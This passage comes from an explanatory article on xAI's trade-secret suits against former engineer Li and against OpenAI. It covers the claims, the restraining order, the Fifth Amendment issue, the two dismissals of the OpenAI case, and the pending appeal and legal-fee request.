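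OpenAI later withdrew the offer and says Li never worked there. The timing and reason are less clear. Beck Reed Riden wrote in one post that OpenAI withdrew the offer shortly after Li accepted, and in a later post that it did so after a court order of 2 September that restricted Li's work for competitors. That order came two weeks after the planned start date, so it cannot explain why Li did not start on time.

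### xAI's case against Li

xAI filed its case against Li on 28 August 2025. It made four claims:

- breach of Li's confidentiality agreement, and of a certificate about returning company material that Li signed on the last day of work
- misappropriation of trade secrets, under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act
- violation of a California law on access to computer data
- fraud

The first two claims require different proof. For misappropriation, xAI has to show that the files contained trade secrets, that it took reasonable measures to protect them, and that Li acquired, disclosed or used them by improper means. The confidentiality agreement covers much more, including any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, so xAI could win on the contract even if it loses on trade secrets.

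xAI's most serious allegation is that Li, with a lawyer present, admitted in a handwritten document to misappropriating confidential information and trade secrets, and admitted it again in meetings. Stempel reported for Reuters in June 2026 that Li "has denied wrongdoing".

A written admission could be strong evidence, depending on its wording, but xAI's allegation paraphrases the document. "Misappropriated" is a legal conclusion, and someone could admit to copying a file without accepting that it held a trade secret or that copying it was unlawful. Li's denial is just as hard to interpret, because Stempel reports it in a few words and does not say whether Li disputes the document itself or xAI's reading of it.

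### The temporary restraining order

On 2 September, five days after xAI sued, the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted the company a temporary restraining order against Li. The order barred Li from:

- possessing, using or disclosing xAI's confidential information
- destroying or altering relevant files, messages or devices
- having any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor
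- discussing generative AI with the staff, suppliers or customers of any competitor

The last two restrictions were to apply until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in Li's possession had been deleted. They were severe for someone who worked on language models, since almost any conversation about work with a friend at another AI company could have broken them. Li also had to hand over personal devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could search them for xAI's material. Judge Lin limited the search to devices and accounts that Li had created or used since joining xAI. Li had to answer written questions within seven days and give sworn testimony within ten.

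To get a temporary order, a company generally has to show that it has a good chance of winning and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. Judge Lin found that xAI's evidence met these requirements, but she did not find Li liable. She had not held a trial, and Li had not yet filed a written opposition.

Li's lawyer also conceded early in the hearing that the judge would issue an order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The order is therefore weaker evidence about the merits than one issued after a full argument. The concession was not an admission either, because a defendant can accept temporary limits while contesting the claims.

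The order was due to expire on 7 October, when the court was scheduled to consider replacing it with a preliminary injunction, which can last until a case ends. Beck Reed Riden later gave the hearing date as 2 December. Judge Lin had said that any agreement to postpone the hearing must also extend the order, so the restrictions probably continued until then. No public report appears to give the hearing's outcome.

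### Li's right to remain silent

Beck Reed Riden reported that Li's lawyers told the court Li was the subject of a federal criminal investigation. There appears to be no public report that prosecutors have charged Li.

The investigation made the civil case harder to defend. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give evidence that could incriminate them. Li's lawyers argued that answering xAI's questions, such as which devices and accounts he had used, would help prosecutors build a case. On 9 September Judge Lin ruled that Li had to attend questioning and respond to xAI's requests, but could refuse to answer particular questions on Fifth Amendment grounds. She also let xAI start seeking evidence from other people and companies.

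If Li refuses to answer questions in the civil case, xAI could ask the court to infer that the answers would have hurt Li's defense. But a person under criminal investigation has good reason to say very little, whatever the facts are. Li's lack of a detailed public reply is therefore poor evidence that xAI's account is correct.

### Why did the judge dismiss the case against OpenAI?

xAI filed the second case on 24 September 2025, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), OpenAI's law firm. xAI alleged that OpenAI had recruited its employees in order to obtain its secrets, and Li was central to the accusation.

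In its formal answer, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had not asked Li to take any code, and that Li had neither given it any nor told it about having any. xAI had treated a link that an OpenAI recruiter sent Li as suspicious, but OpenAI replied that the link led to documents about pay and benefits and that Li could not upload anything there. OpenAI's statements, like xAI's complaint, are one party's account, and no court has tested them at trial.

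When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case early on, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a legal wrong. On 24 February 2026, Judge Lin decided that xAI's allegations against OpenAI did not. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her as writing that allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent". Eight people had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time, and xAI accused some of them of taking information, but that was not enough to infer that OpenAI had encouraged them to take it or had used it.

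California law made the gap in xAI's case harder to fill. Courts in some states accept the "inevitable disclosure" argument that a person who moves to a similar job at a rival will inevitably use the old employer's secrets there. California courts reject it because it would in effect stop people from changing jobs. Li had never started at OpenAI, so xAI also could not plausibly argue that Li had used its secrets at work there.

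A company can sometimes support its case by observing a rival's product. Beck Reed Riden gives the example of *WeRide v. Huang*, a 2019 dispute over self-driving cars. An expert testified that the defendants could not have developed the driving abilities they demonstrated within ten weeks of a former WeRide executive's departure, and the court accepted this as support for an injunction. The same argument would be much harder to make about a language model, because AI companies improve their models all the time and an outsider has no good way to trace a particular improvement to a stolen file.

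### The presentation Li gave to OpenAI

Judge Lin gave xAI until 17 March to file an amended complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate first, but she refused on 9 March, saying it should have investigated before suing (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

The new complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted secrets from Li because it knew its next ChatGPT update "could not compete" with Grok 4 on complex reasoning, and that it sought them by asking him to talk about his past work.

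On 15 June 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the case again, this time with prejudice, so xAI cannot refile the same claims unless a higher court revives them. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and that such a request does not show OpenAI wanted Li to reveal anything confidential. Otherwise, she wrote, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work". Bloomberg Government reported that she took the same view of OpenAI's efforts to determine where Li would fit best.

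I find this convincing. Nearly every company that recruits from a competitor has some interest in what the competitor does well, so that interest alone doesn't show that an interview was improper. Li also had published research to discuss, and a presentation about past work need not contain secrets. An instruction to bring confidential files, or a job offer that depended on them, would have been very different.

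xAI also had to deal with the possibility that Li had volunteered something confidential. A company that receives a secret can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the person passing it on has no right to do so. But Judge Lin found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed any secrets. At most, the complaint described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the federal act, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

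### The appeal and the request for legal fees

On 13 July 2026 xAI gave notice that it would appeal. The same day, OpenAI asked Judge Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal fees. OpenAI argued that xAI had sued in bad faith to discourage employees from joining a rival, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026).

Winning the case does not entitle OpenAI to legal fees. The federal act allows a court to award fees against a company that brings a trade-secret claim in bad faith, and most courts require proof that the claim had no reasonable basis and that the company had an improper motive. Beck Reed Riden says such awards are rare. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers California overturned a fee award because even a meritless claim does not justify one without evidence of an improper motive.

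Judge Lin's remark that xAI should have investigated before suing may help OpenAI meet the first requirement. The second will probably be harder to meet. xAI had alleged that employees took its files, and a company in that position could sue a rival out of real concern, even with too little evidence against the rival.

The latest reports on the appeal and the fee request date from 14 and 15 July 2026. No decision on either appears to have been published since.

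### What is still undecided about Li

OpenAI was the only defendant in that case, and the two dismissals concern its conduct. They don't decide whether Li did anything wrong.

In her February ruling, Judge Lin was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she had to take xAI's allegations as true. Her statement that "several employees took its confidential information" before leaving xAI, as quoted by Courthouse News Service, is therefore not a finding of fact. Her point was that even if the allegations were true, they did not implicate OpenAI.

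She also wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees", meaning that it may have alleged enough for those claims to proceed. This suggested that xAI's accusations against individuals were legally stronger than its accusations against OpenAI, but she did not predict that xAI would win.

The main factual questions in Li's case are still whether Li copied the files xAI describes, what was in them, and what admissions the handwritten document contains. If xAI proves the copying, a court would still have to decide whether the files held trade secrets and whether Li broke the confidentiality agreement. A successful appeal in the OpenAI case would only allow xAI to pursue its claims against OpenAI again, so it would not settle any of these questions.

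The latest published report on the case against Li appears to be Stempel's, which The Jakarta Post carried on 16 June 2026. xAI was still suing Li then, and no trial, settlement or judgment had been reported.
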